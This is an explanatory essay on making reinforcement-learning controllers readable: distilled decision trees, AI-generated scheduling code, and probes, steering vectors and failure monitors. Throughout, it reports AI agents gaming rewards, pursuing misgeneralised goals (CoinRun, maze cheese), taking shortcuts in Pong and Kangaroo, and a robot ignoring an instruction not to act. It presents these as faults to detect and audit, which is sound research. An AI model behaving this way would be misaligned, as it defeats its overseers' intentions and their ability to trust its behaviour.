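A SHAP chart can misdescribe the policy it explains, because the chart and the policy come from separate programs. A company can avoid this problem by deploying a *readable policy*, which is a small decision tree, set of rules or program that a person can inspect and edit. The equipment then runs on the same rules that the person reads.

Here is an invented policy for a heat pump that makes a decision every five minutes:

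```
if room < 19 °C:                     heat at full power
else if price > 30 cents per kWh:    switch off
else if room < 21 °C:                heat at half power
else:                                switch off
```

An operator who finds the heating off at 20 °C can see that the second line caused this, and that the heating will run at half power when electricity gets cheaper. A manager who wants a warmer minimum can change 19 to 20 without retraining anything.

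### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

It is hard to learn a good tree directly by trial and error. In one test on balancing a pole, an older method that did so scored 104 out of 200 after 200,000 attempts. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, instead train a neural network first and then copy it into a tree. Their method, VIPER, works as follows:

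1. Run the trained network and record the states it reaches.
2. Label each state with the network's action.
3. Give each state a weight that reflects how much a wrong action could cost there.
4. Draw a training set in which states with higher weights appear more often, and fit a decision tree to it.
5. Run the new tree, label the states it reaches with the network's actions, add them to the data and fit another tree.
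6. Repeat for a set number of rounds and keep the best tree.

The fifth step matters because the tree makes mistakes that the network doesn't, and so reaches states that the network never visited. The network can still supply the right action for those states. This step normally requires a simulator, since few operators would let a partly trained tree control a real plant.

The weight of state $s$ is

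$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the return the network expects from its own choice, and the second term is the return after the worst possible action. Suppose that on a mild afternoon heating is worth −11 and switching off −10, so the weight is 1. On a freezing night, heating is worth −20 and switching off −120, so the weight is 100. The freezing night will appear about 100 times as often in the training set, and the tree will use more of its limited number of questions to get it right.

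A copy trained without weighting states by their importance can agree with the network almost everywhere and still be useless. Bastani and colleagues constructed a task in which one copy earns nothing because it disagrees with the best policy at a single step, while another earns almost the full reward despite disagreeing nearly everywhere.

The weights also make trees smaller. The table compares VIPER with DAgger, an older method that uses the same loop without weights, on the video game Pong:

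| Score (maximum 21) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Gaining the last point of performance makes the VIPER tree six times as large, so someone who has to read it might prefer the smaller tree. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that even VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

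Bastani and colleagues also made a 31-node tree that copied a neural network's policy for a simplified Pong, in which the player only has to keep the ball in play. The tree scored perfectly in 50 test games. They then used a theorem prover to check every possible starting position and found one near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position, but the researchers had no way to tell whether it failed from others.

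The researchers examined the failure, found a region where the tree chose a clearly poor action, and added one question at the top of the tree to choose a safer action. The prover then confirmed in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. The proof depends on exact equations for the game. The researchers did not have these for the original Atari version, so they could not do the same there, and a chemical plant would pose a similar problem.

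### Google's seven-line scheduling function

Google preferred a short program to a learned network for Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. If jobs use up a machine's memory while half its processors are idle, those processors are stranded, because no other job will fit. Google's paper *AlphaEvolve* describes how a system of the same name searched for a better rule for assigning jobs. Language models proposed changes to the existing rule, a simulator scored each version on past workloads, and good versions were changed further.

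The result is a seven-line function that gives each machine a score:

$$\text{score}=-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and $m$ is the same for memory. Borg favours the machine with the highest score, though it also considers other objectives. With invented numbers, for a job that needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory:

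| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | $c$ | $m$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 20 | 16 GB | 0.1 | 0.5 | −5.8 |
| C | 20 | 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

Machine B does worst because the job would take half of its free memory but only a tenth of its free cores. Machine C does best because it has plenty of both.

An engineer can also find possible problems by reading the function. The code calls its two variables "residuals", although they measure what the job takes rather than what remains. A job that needed no memory would make the function divide by zero, so the engineer would want to check that other code prevents this.

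Google tested the function on recent workloads that the search had not used, then deployed it across all its data centres. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. Borg excludes unsuitable machines before the function ranks the rest, so a bad score can waste capacity but can't send a job to a machine unable to run it. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the function had been in use for over a year.

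According to the paper, Google chose this function over a deep reinforcement learning approach because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. If so, Google did not have to give up performance for readability. But the paper gives no performance figure for the reinforcement learning approach; the 0.7% is the gain over the previous rule. The paper also gives no example of an engineer fixing a fault by reading the code, although that may well have happened.

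### More programs written by AI

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports several later uses. New rules for reorganising stored data in Google's Spanner database cut the data written per request by 20%. The logistics company FM Logistic improved its routing by 10.4%, saving over 15,000 km of travel a year. The announcement doesn't include the code, so outsiders can't judge how readable these programs are.

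Deployment still seems to be rare elsewhere. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) finds that only AlphaEvolve reports production use among the scheduling studies it compares. It also warns that generated policies can fit the simulator too closely, and that several studies found reward hacking. A readable program can exploit a flawed reward just as a network can, but a reviewer has some chance of spotting this in the code. *Teacher-Aware Evolution of Heuristic Programs from Learned Optimization Policies* (2026) recommends code review and tests under representative operating conditions.

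Coding agents can also write a whole policy. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the source code of simulated tasks and had it write and revise control programs. The programs beat standard reinforcement learning methods in 15 of 16 tasks, where those methods didn't use a model of the environment. They did worse when the agent had only recorded data to work from and the task needed fine movement. On simulated walking and running, for example, they averaged 60 points, compared with 81 for the best learned method.

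The agent's programs did at least as well without the source code in 8 of the 16 tasks, so the fact that a real plant has no source code may matter less than it seems.

The experiments also show that readable programs can be fragile. Some programs guided a character through a maze using a view of 7 × 7 squares. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the view to 5 × 5, the success rate fell from 100% to 1% or less in all four tasks. The agent then revised each program once, without running it, and the success rate returned to at least 98%.

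Revision was less reliable in a combat game. With a shorter range of vision, one program's win rate fell from 100% to 6%, and revision raised it only to 34%. With a longer range, another program won 98% of its games before revision and 71% afterwards. An edit that looks sensible in the code can still make the policy worse, so engineers should test the edited policy as they would a new one.

### Trees for heating and cooling

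An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, built decision trees to set temperatures in a simulated five-zone building during January. They compared the trees with CLUE, a controller that plans with neural networks. The savings below are relative to the building's default rules:

| | Pittsburgh | Tucson |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by CLUE (kWh a month) | 129.6 | 32.5 |
| Saved by the tree (kWh a month) | 149.6 | 71.8 |
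| Nodes in the tree | 1,199 | 3,291 |
| Nodes that needed correction | 0 | 88 |

The researchers report that the trees saved 68.4% more energy, but this is an average of the two cities' percentages. Adding up the kilowatt-hours for both cities gives 37%.

The trees did well partly because they removed noise. They copied a planner that searches at random, so in the same situation it could choose a heating setpoint of 15 °C or 22 °C, each more than 10% of the time. An and colleagues ran the planner repeatedly and trained the tree on its most frequent choice. A neural network trained on the same choices might have improved as well, so the savings are not clear evidence that readability helps.

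The tree was much easier to check against a rule than a network would be, because each *leaf*, or end point, holds one decision and a program can work out exactly which readings lead to it. An and colleagues required the setpoint to be above the room temperature whenever the room was too cold. In Tucson, 88 of the 1,646 leaves broke this rule, and the researchers changed those setpoints to the middle of the comfort range. They accept that this could sometimes overshoot.

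At one minute per leaf, a person would need 27 hours to check the Tucson tree. The program checked the leaves, so an engineer would only have to look at the 88 failures. If the company made a new tree from new data, it would lose the corrections, so it should keep the check and run it on the new tree.

Smaller trees are possible for simpler equipment. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees*, Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025) built trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 questions to imitate a network that controls a simulated heat pump. The network has four inputs: the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the lowest comfortable temperature. The researchers' method adds each new question where the tree differs most from the network, instead of extending every branch equally. With enough questions, these lopsided trees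 came closer to the network's reward than full trees of the same size. The researchers assumed that fewer questions make a tree easier to read, but did not test this with people. The heat pump maker Daikin funded the work.

Some policies are hard to copy as decision trees. *LC-Opt* (2025) made two trees from a policy for liquid cooling in data centres, and the tree that controlled the valves for groups of servers performed much worse than the other. An engineer should therefore test each tree separately before using it to replace any part of a neural network.

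### The shortcut in Pong

Reading a policy can reveal a fault that nobody was looking for. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents that make decisions from *concepts*, which are quantities that people have names for:

1. An object detector lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as position and size.
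2. Formulas chosen by people calculate relations between the objects, such as distance and speed.
3. A small network learns to play from these quantities.
4. VIPER turns the network into a tree.

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The tree showed that the agent compared the height of its own paddle with that of its opponent's and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, so the heights of that paddle and the ball have a correlation above 99%.

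The researchers then made the opponent's paddle invisible while it went on playing. Both their agent and ordinary neural-network agents dropped to the level of random play. Saliency maps had not revealed the problem because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one might expect if an agent were playing properly.

Delfosse and colleagues fixed the fault by removing the opponent from the objects the agent could use. The new agent could play both versions of the game. They could not have made this change to an ordinary network that works from images, because such a network has no list of objects to edit.

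In a second case, the game Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor to rescue a young kangaroo, but agents earned more points by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. After the researchers added a reward for getting closer to the young kangaroo, the agent completed the level. The tree made the behaviour easy to trace, but somebody still had to know what the game's designers intended.

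Across nine games, the concept-based agents scored at least about as well as ordinary ones. The comparison somewhat favors the concept-based agents, because people had chosen the relevant concepts and, in some games, added rewards. The object positions were also nearly perfect, since the program read them from the game's memory. When the researchers added errors to the positions, a version that kept the small network instead of the tree did noticeably worse only in Kangaroo.

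Robots can't look up the objects around them in memory, as a controller playing a video game can. A tree that worked directly from a camera image would test conditions such as whether pixel 3,412 is brighter than 0.4, which mean nothing to a supervisor. A vision network can identify the objects in the image first, but it passes any mistakes on to the tree. Plant controllers have an advantage because most of their inputs are already named measurements.

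### Following one decision and understanding the whole policy

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, distinguish working out a single action from reading the entire policy, although "readable" can refer to either. A large tree can make single actions easy to work out even when the whole policy is too long to read. If the Tucson tree were evenly balanced, an operator could trace any one decision through about 11 questions, but would have to read thousands of nodes to learn everything the policy might do.

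Kohler and colleagues copied neural networks into about 40,000 simpler policies, including trees, linear formulas and smaller networks. On simple control tasks, the copies almost always matched the originals. On simulated robots and Atari games, they fell short on average. Small networks tended to score best on the simple tasks and trees on the Atari games. No type had the best balance of readability and performance on every task. The researchers measured readability by run time and file size, so these results don't show how well people would understand the policies.

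Even someone who understands every line of a policy can miss what its rules do over time. Suppose the room is at 19 °C on an evening when electricity is expensive. At that price, the heat pump policy at the start of this section switches the heating off at 19 °C and runs it at full power at 18.9 °C. If five minutes of heating at full power warms the room by 0.1 °C, and five minutes without heating cools it by the same amount, the heat pump will switch on or off every five minutes.

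Between 17:00 and 21:00, the heat pump would start 24 times, which could wear it out early. Each rule is reasonable by itself, and the problem appears only when the rules interact with the room. An engineer could find it by working through a cold evening on paper or in a simulator, then fix it by keeping the pump running until the room reaches 19.5 °C.

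## Reading and steering the network's internal representations

When no small tree or program performs well enough, a company may have to keep the neural network, but engineers can still examine its internal calculations. For each observation, the network calculates thousands of intermediate numbers, called *activations*, before it outputs an action. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out what these numbers represent and how they produce behaviour.

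### Skilled behaviour with the wrong goal

These researchers would most like to catch *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a policy stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal nobody intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, demonstrates it in the video game CoinRun. The agent starts on the left and earns a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the team moved the coin, the agent still avoided the enemies, but it often missed the coin and ran to the end.

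Checking the reward or the training records would not have revealed the fault. The reward was correct, and "get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same actions when the coin is always on the right. A heating controller could have the same fault. If electricity was always cheap at night during training, the policy may have learned to charge its tank at night rather than when electricity is cheap, and nobody could tell the difference until the tariff changed.

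The fix can be simple once someone has thought of the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last 20% of each level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that, in simple grid worlds, training methods based on regret (how far a policy falls short of the best achievable score) resisted the fault better than random variation did.

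### Probes, edits and sparse autoencoders

A *linear probe* estimates one quantity from the activations:

$$\hat y=w^{\top}g+b$$

Here $g$ is the list of activations. Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to recorded examples with known answers. If the answer is a category, such as a direction, they fit one set of weights per category and choose the category with the highest score.

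A probe may pick up information that the network never uses. To find out whether the information affects behaviour, researchers change the activations and watch what happens. The simplest edit adds a *steering vector* $v$ with strength $\alpha$:

$$g'=g+\alpha v$$

The vector can be the probe's weights or the difference between activations in two situations, such as with and without an object in view.

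Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, calculate the smallest edit that brings a probe's estimate to a target $y^*$:

$$g'=g+(y^*-\hat y)\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

Suppose a probe estimates the height of a robot's arm in centimeters from two activations, with $w=(3,4)$ and $b=0$. The activations $(2,1)$ give an estimate of 10 cm. To lower the estimate to 5 cm, the program adds $(-0.6,-0.8)$ to the activations, which gives $(1.4,0.2)$. The probe will now give 5 cm, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the arm will be 5 cm high.

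Probes require someone to choose the quantity beforehand. A *sparse autoencoder* instead tries to split the activations into separate *features* without being told what to look for. This is useful because a network can represent more quantities than it has activations, so each activation mixes several. The autoencoder rebuilds the activations as a sum of directions $u_i$, each multiplied by a strength $f_i\ge 0$, and training minimises

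$$\lVert g-\hat g\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\,,\qquad \hat g=b_d+\sum_i f_i u_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations $\hat g$, where $b_d$ is a constant. The second keeps most features at zero at any one time. Someone still has to find out what each feature tracks.

### Changing how a maze agent pursues cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

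The team first looked only at behaviour. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, the agent reached the cheese 71% of the time. The team could correctly predict the outcome in 82% of mazes using just three distances, including the one from the fork to the cheese.

The researchers then found that 11 of 128 grids of activations inside the network seemed to mark the cheese's position. To test this, they replaced those activations with ones from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The grids therefore mostly track the cheese, though they carry some other information.

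Raising one of the 32,768 activations in that layer often drew the agent to the matching part of the maze. The team also made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations without cheese from those with it. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a vector for the top-right corner attracted the agent to that corner, but subtracting it did not repel the agent.

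An operator could not assume that such a vector works in both directions. The edits were also less effective than moving the cheese, so the agent probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the team did not find. If a policy has more than one way of tracking an unwanted goal, an edit that seems to remove the goal may leave part of it in place.

### Reading plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Two teams studied networks that had learned the game by trial and error, without being given a model of how it works.

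In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. The predictions form arrows from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. The arrows became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait before moving.

The team then built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They used the probes' weights as steering vectors to favour the longer option. In the layer where this worked best, the agent took the long path 99% of the time and pushed the box along the long route 81% of the time. With random vectors of similar size, the rates were 28% and 4%.

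In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used standard hard levels instead of specially built ones. Their probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Of these methods, it gives operators the most direct prediction of what the controller will do next.

Changing the network's plan was harder than reading it. Edits redirected a box as intended in only 49% of cases. A probe for the agent's own movements was also fairly accurate, but edits based on it worked 7% of the time. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually returned to a better plan.

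Plants are less predictable than Sokoban, where nothing moves unless the agent moves it. Changes in weather and demand can make a controller's plan outdated within minutes. Some controllers, such as BCOOLER with its 15-minute horizon, may not have a long plan to read.

The Sokoban agent sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a level, although each step reduced its reward. It had apparently learned to do this to get more time for calculation. According to the probes, its plans were worse than usual when it began a circle, and they improved faster while it walked. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the agent to wait for six steps first, about 75% of the early circles disappeared.

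This is a good example of internal evidence helping to tell a fault from useful behaviour. However, the waiting test is at least as convincing as the probes, and an engineer could run it without looking inside the network. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later traced part of the calculation, which extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

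### Steering robots

*Vision-language-action models* turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The ones below learned mainly by imitating people, so findings about them are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for parts of the network associated with words such as "slow" or "up", and held those parts' activations at a fixed value. In simulation, "fast" edits moved a robot arm 28% further on average than "slow" ones. With a real arm, "low" and "slow" edits had clear effects, but "high" and "fast" edits looked much like no edit.

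In the speed test on the real arm, the robot carried out only the unedited movements, while the program calculated what the edited network would have done at each step. The test therefore doesn't show whether a slowed robot would have finished the job. Häon and colleagues warn that an edit may not separate "slow and careful" from "slow and stuck".

An edit of fixed strength can also go too far. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot that carried a mug too low to place it correctly. A fixed edit raised the arm so much that it hit the top of the microwave. The paper proposes using feedback to adjust the strength. Buurmeijer and colleagues similarly recalculate their edit at every step and skip it if the estimate is already within range. On simulated and real robots, this kept movements within the chosen limits more often while preserving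 task performance, and it added about 1% to computing time.

For a simple limit such as height, though, an ordinary program beneath the policy could check the commanded position directly. Internal edits seem more useful for preferences that are hard to write as limits, such as which object to pick up.

*Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to steer a policy, trained by reinforcement learning, that flies small drones to their destinations while avoiding obstacles. The team trained a second policy to edit selected sparse-autoencoder features at every step, leaving the original network unchanged. The edits made the drones follow a speed profile, keep a formation or avoid surveillance cameras. The team tested the method in simulation and on real drones.

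Das and colleagues point out that a retrained policy has to be validated again. An edited policy needs testing too, because it behaves in new ways, and the operator now has two learned policies to supervise instead of one.

Editing a feature can even have the opposite of the intended effect. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) held individual features at high values to see how the arm moved. In one robot model, steering this way worked for 12 of 14 kinds of movement. In another, holding the feature for movement in the positive direction along an axis at a high value cut such movements from 36% of steps to 6%. The label correctly described when the feature was active, but an operator who used it to steer the arm would have sent it the opposite way.

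### Warnings from inside the network

Ahmed and colleagues mainly wanted to detect failures. They gave features names from a fixed list, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", and kept a name only if it was right at least 90% of the time on new attempts. A monitor combines the features' recent activity into a score and raises an alarm when the score stays too high. For example, if "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, the robot may be about to close its gripper too early.

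In simulated tests with one robot model, the monitor caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms on 3% of successes. A similar monitor that used all the activations, without named features, caught 95% with 6% false alarms. Most of the feature monitor's alarms came after the failure had started, with a typical delay of 10 to 28 steps across the simulated tests compared, but a simple timer took 49 to 158. Many other detectors have yet to show such an advantage over a timer.

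Results on a real robot were weaker, and the main monitors did not clearly beat chance. The best version caught 8 of 11 failures at putting a pot and its lid on a stove, with one false alarm. Its alarm typically sounded two seconds before the human operator stopped the arm. Since the operator usually needed about two seconds to react, the alarm came at roughly the moment things went wrong, which might still be early enough to prevent a spill.

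The monitor's explanations were often wrong. A language model turned the active features into a short note. The note gave the correct type of failure in 15 of 48 simulated cases with one robot model and in 3 of 8 cases on the stove task. A supervisor could reasonably stop the robot when the alarm sounds, but should look for the cause without relying on the note.

### Retraining and industrial use

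BCOOLER's daily retraining would be a serious problem for these tools, because a probe depends on what each activation represented when the engineers fitted it. If retraining swapped the roles of the two activations in the arm height example, the network could behave as before, but the probe would calculate $3\times1+4\times2=11$ cm instead of 10. An edit based on the old weights would also be wrong.

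Real retraining may change much less than this. Häon and colleagues compared a robot model before and after further training and found that most of the largest changes involved its codes for movements rather than ordinary words. But they found that the meaning of an internal direction can shift between models, tasks and times, and they say they do not yet fully understand how further training affects steering. None of these studies reports testing old probes or edits on a policy retrained daily.

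Engineers could refit a probe after each retraining and test it on recent records. This would be easy for a prediction such as "a second chiller will start within the hour", because they would soon know whether it was right. Edits would be harder to recheck, since engineers would have to try them in a simulator or on the plant.

A search of research preprints from June 2025 onwards found no case of anyone using probes, activation edits or sparse autoencoders on a deployed industrial controller. The search did not cover news or company announcements, so it may have missed unpublished or less visible cases. The closest match was the compressed-air study by Bezold and colleagues, who did not study the policy's activations or run the policy on the real system.

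### The case for audits before deployment

Researchers in this field mostly don't claim to be building tools for shift staff. Mini and colleagues argue that behavioural tests can mislead, because a policy may do well in all of them and still pursue an unintended goal later. Taufeeque and colleagues hope that identifying a network's goal directly will let people monitor and correct it. These methods would suit an audit before deployment much better than an incident, because an audit would give engineers weeks to work on a network that isn't changing.

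For the CoinRun agent, an auditor could edit the activations that represent the coin's position. If the agent's path stayed the same, the coin would probably not be its goal. But moving the coin in the game is an easier and clearer test. Looking inside the network would be more useful when engineers can't create the right test or don't know which test to try.

There is little evidence yet that reading a network's internal representations reveals faults that weren't already known. Mini and colleagues chose their agent because they already knew it misgeneralised. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) also started from a known weakness: robot models that succeed in over 90% of standard tests can fail when someone moves an object by a few centimetres.

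Grant and colleagues recorded a network's activations while a robot performed one task, then inserted them while it attempted another. One model followed the recorded path in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. In tests on a real arm, they moved the object 10–15 cm after the recording, and the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. They conclude that the network ties its movements to fixed coordinates, which could explain the weakness.

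That conclusion may be too strong. The inserted activations were close to the network's output, so inserting them may be almost the same as replaying the movement. Without them, the arm went to the object's new position.

When the researchers told the same model not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts, even though a probe could tell with over 99% accuracy what kind of instruction the network had received. An auditor who relied on the probe might have concluded that the robot would obey, but testing it with the instruction showed that it did not.

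Sparse autoencoders can also leave out information the robot needs. Grant and colleagues replaced a robot model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, averaged over the steps of the planned movement. The reconstruction preserved over 95% of the variation in the activations, but the robot's success rate fell from 90% to 3%. Keeping the steps separate prevented most of this drop in that model. An auditor should therefore check that the robot still works with the reconstructed activations before trusting interpretations of the autoencoder's features.

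Reading the policy itself can also expose this kind of fault, as it did in Pong. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), researchers read a decision tree that had learned to cross a small grid with lava and saw that it had not learned the general goal. Tests that moved the goal and lava confirmed this, and retraining on varied grids fixed the fault.

Auditors could also start from how a policy was trained. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined agents from over 100 training procedures, each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, to see whether the training predicts which goals they will pursue. An auditor could use such predictions to decide which wrong goals to test for.

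A fair trial of internal methods would give two groups of engineers the same policies, some with a hidden fault that ordinary tests miss. Both groups would have a simulator where they could move objects and change conditions, but only one would have access to the activations. If that group found more faults in the same time, companies would have a good reason to add these methods to their audits.
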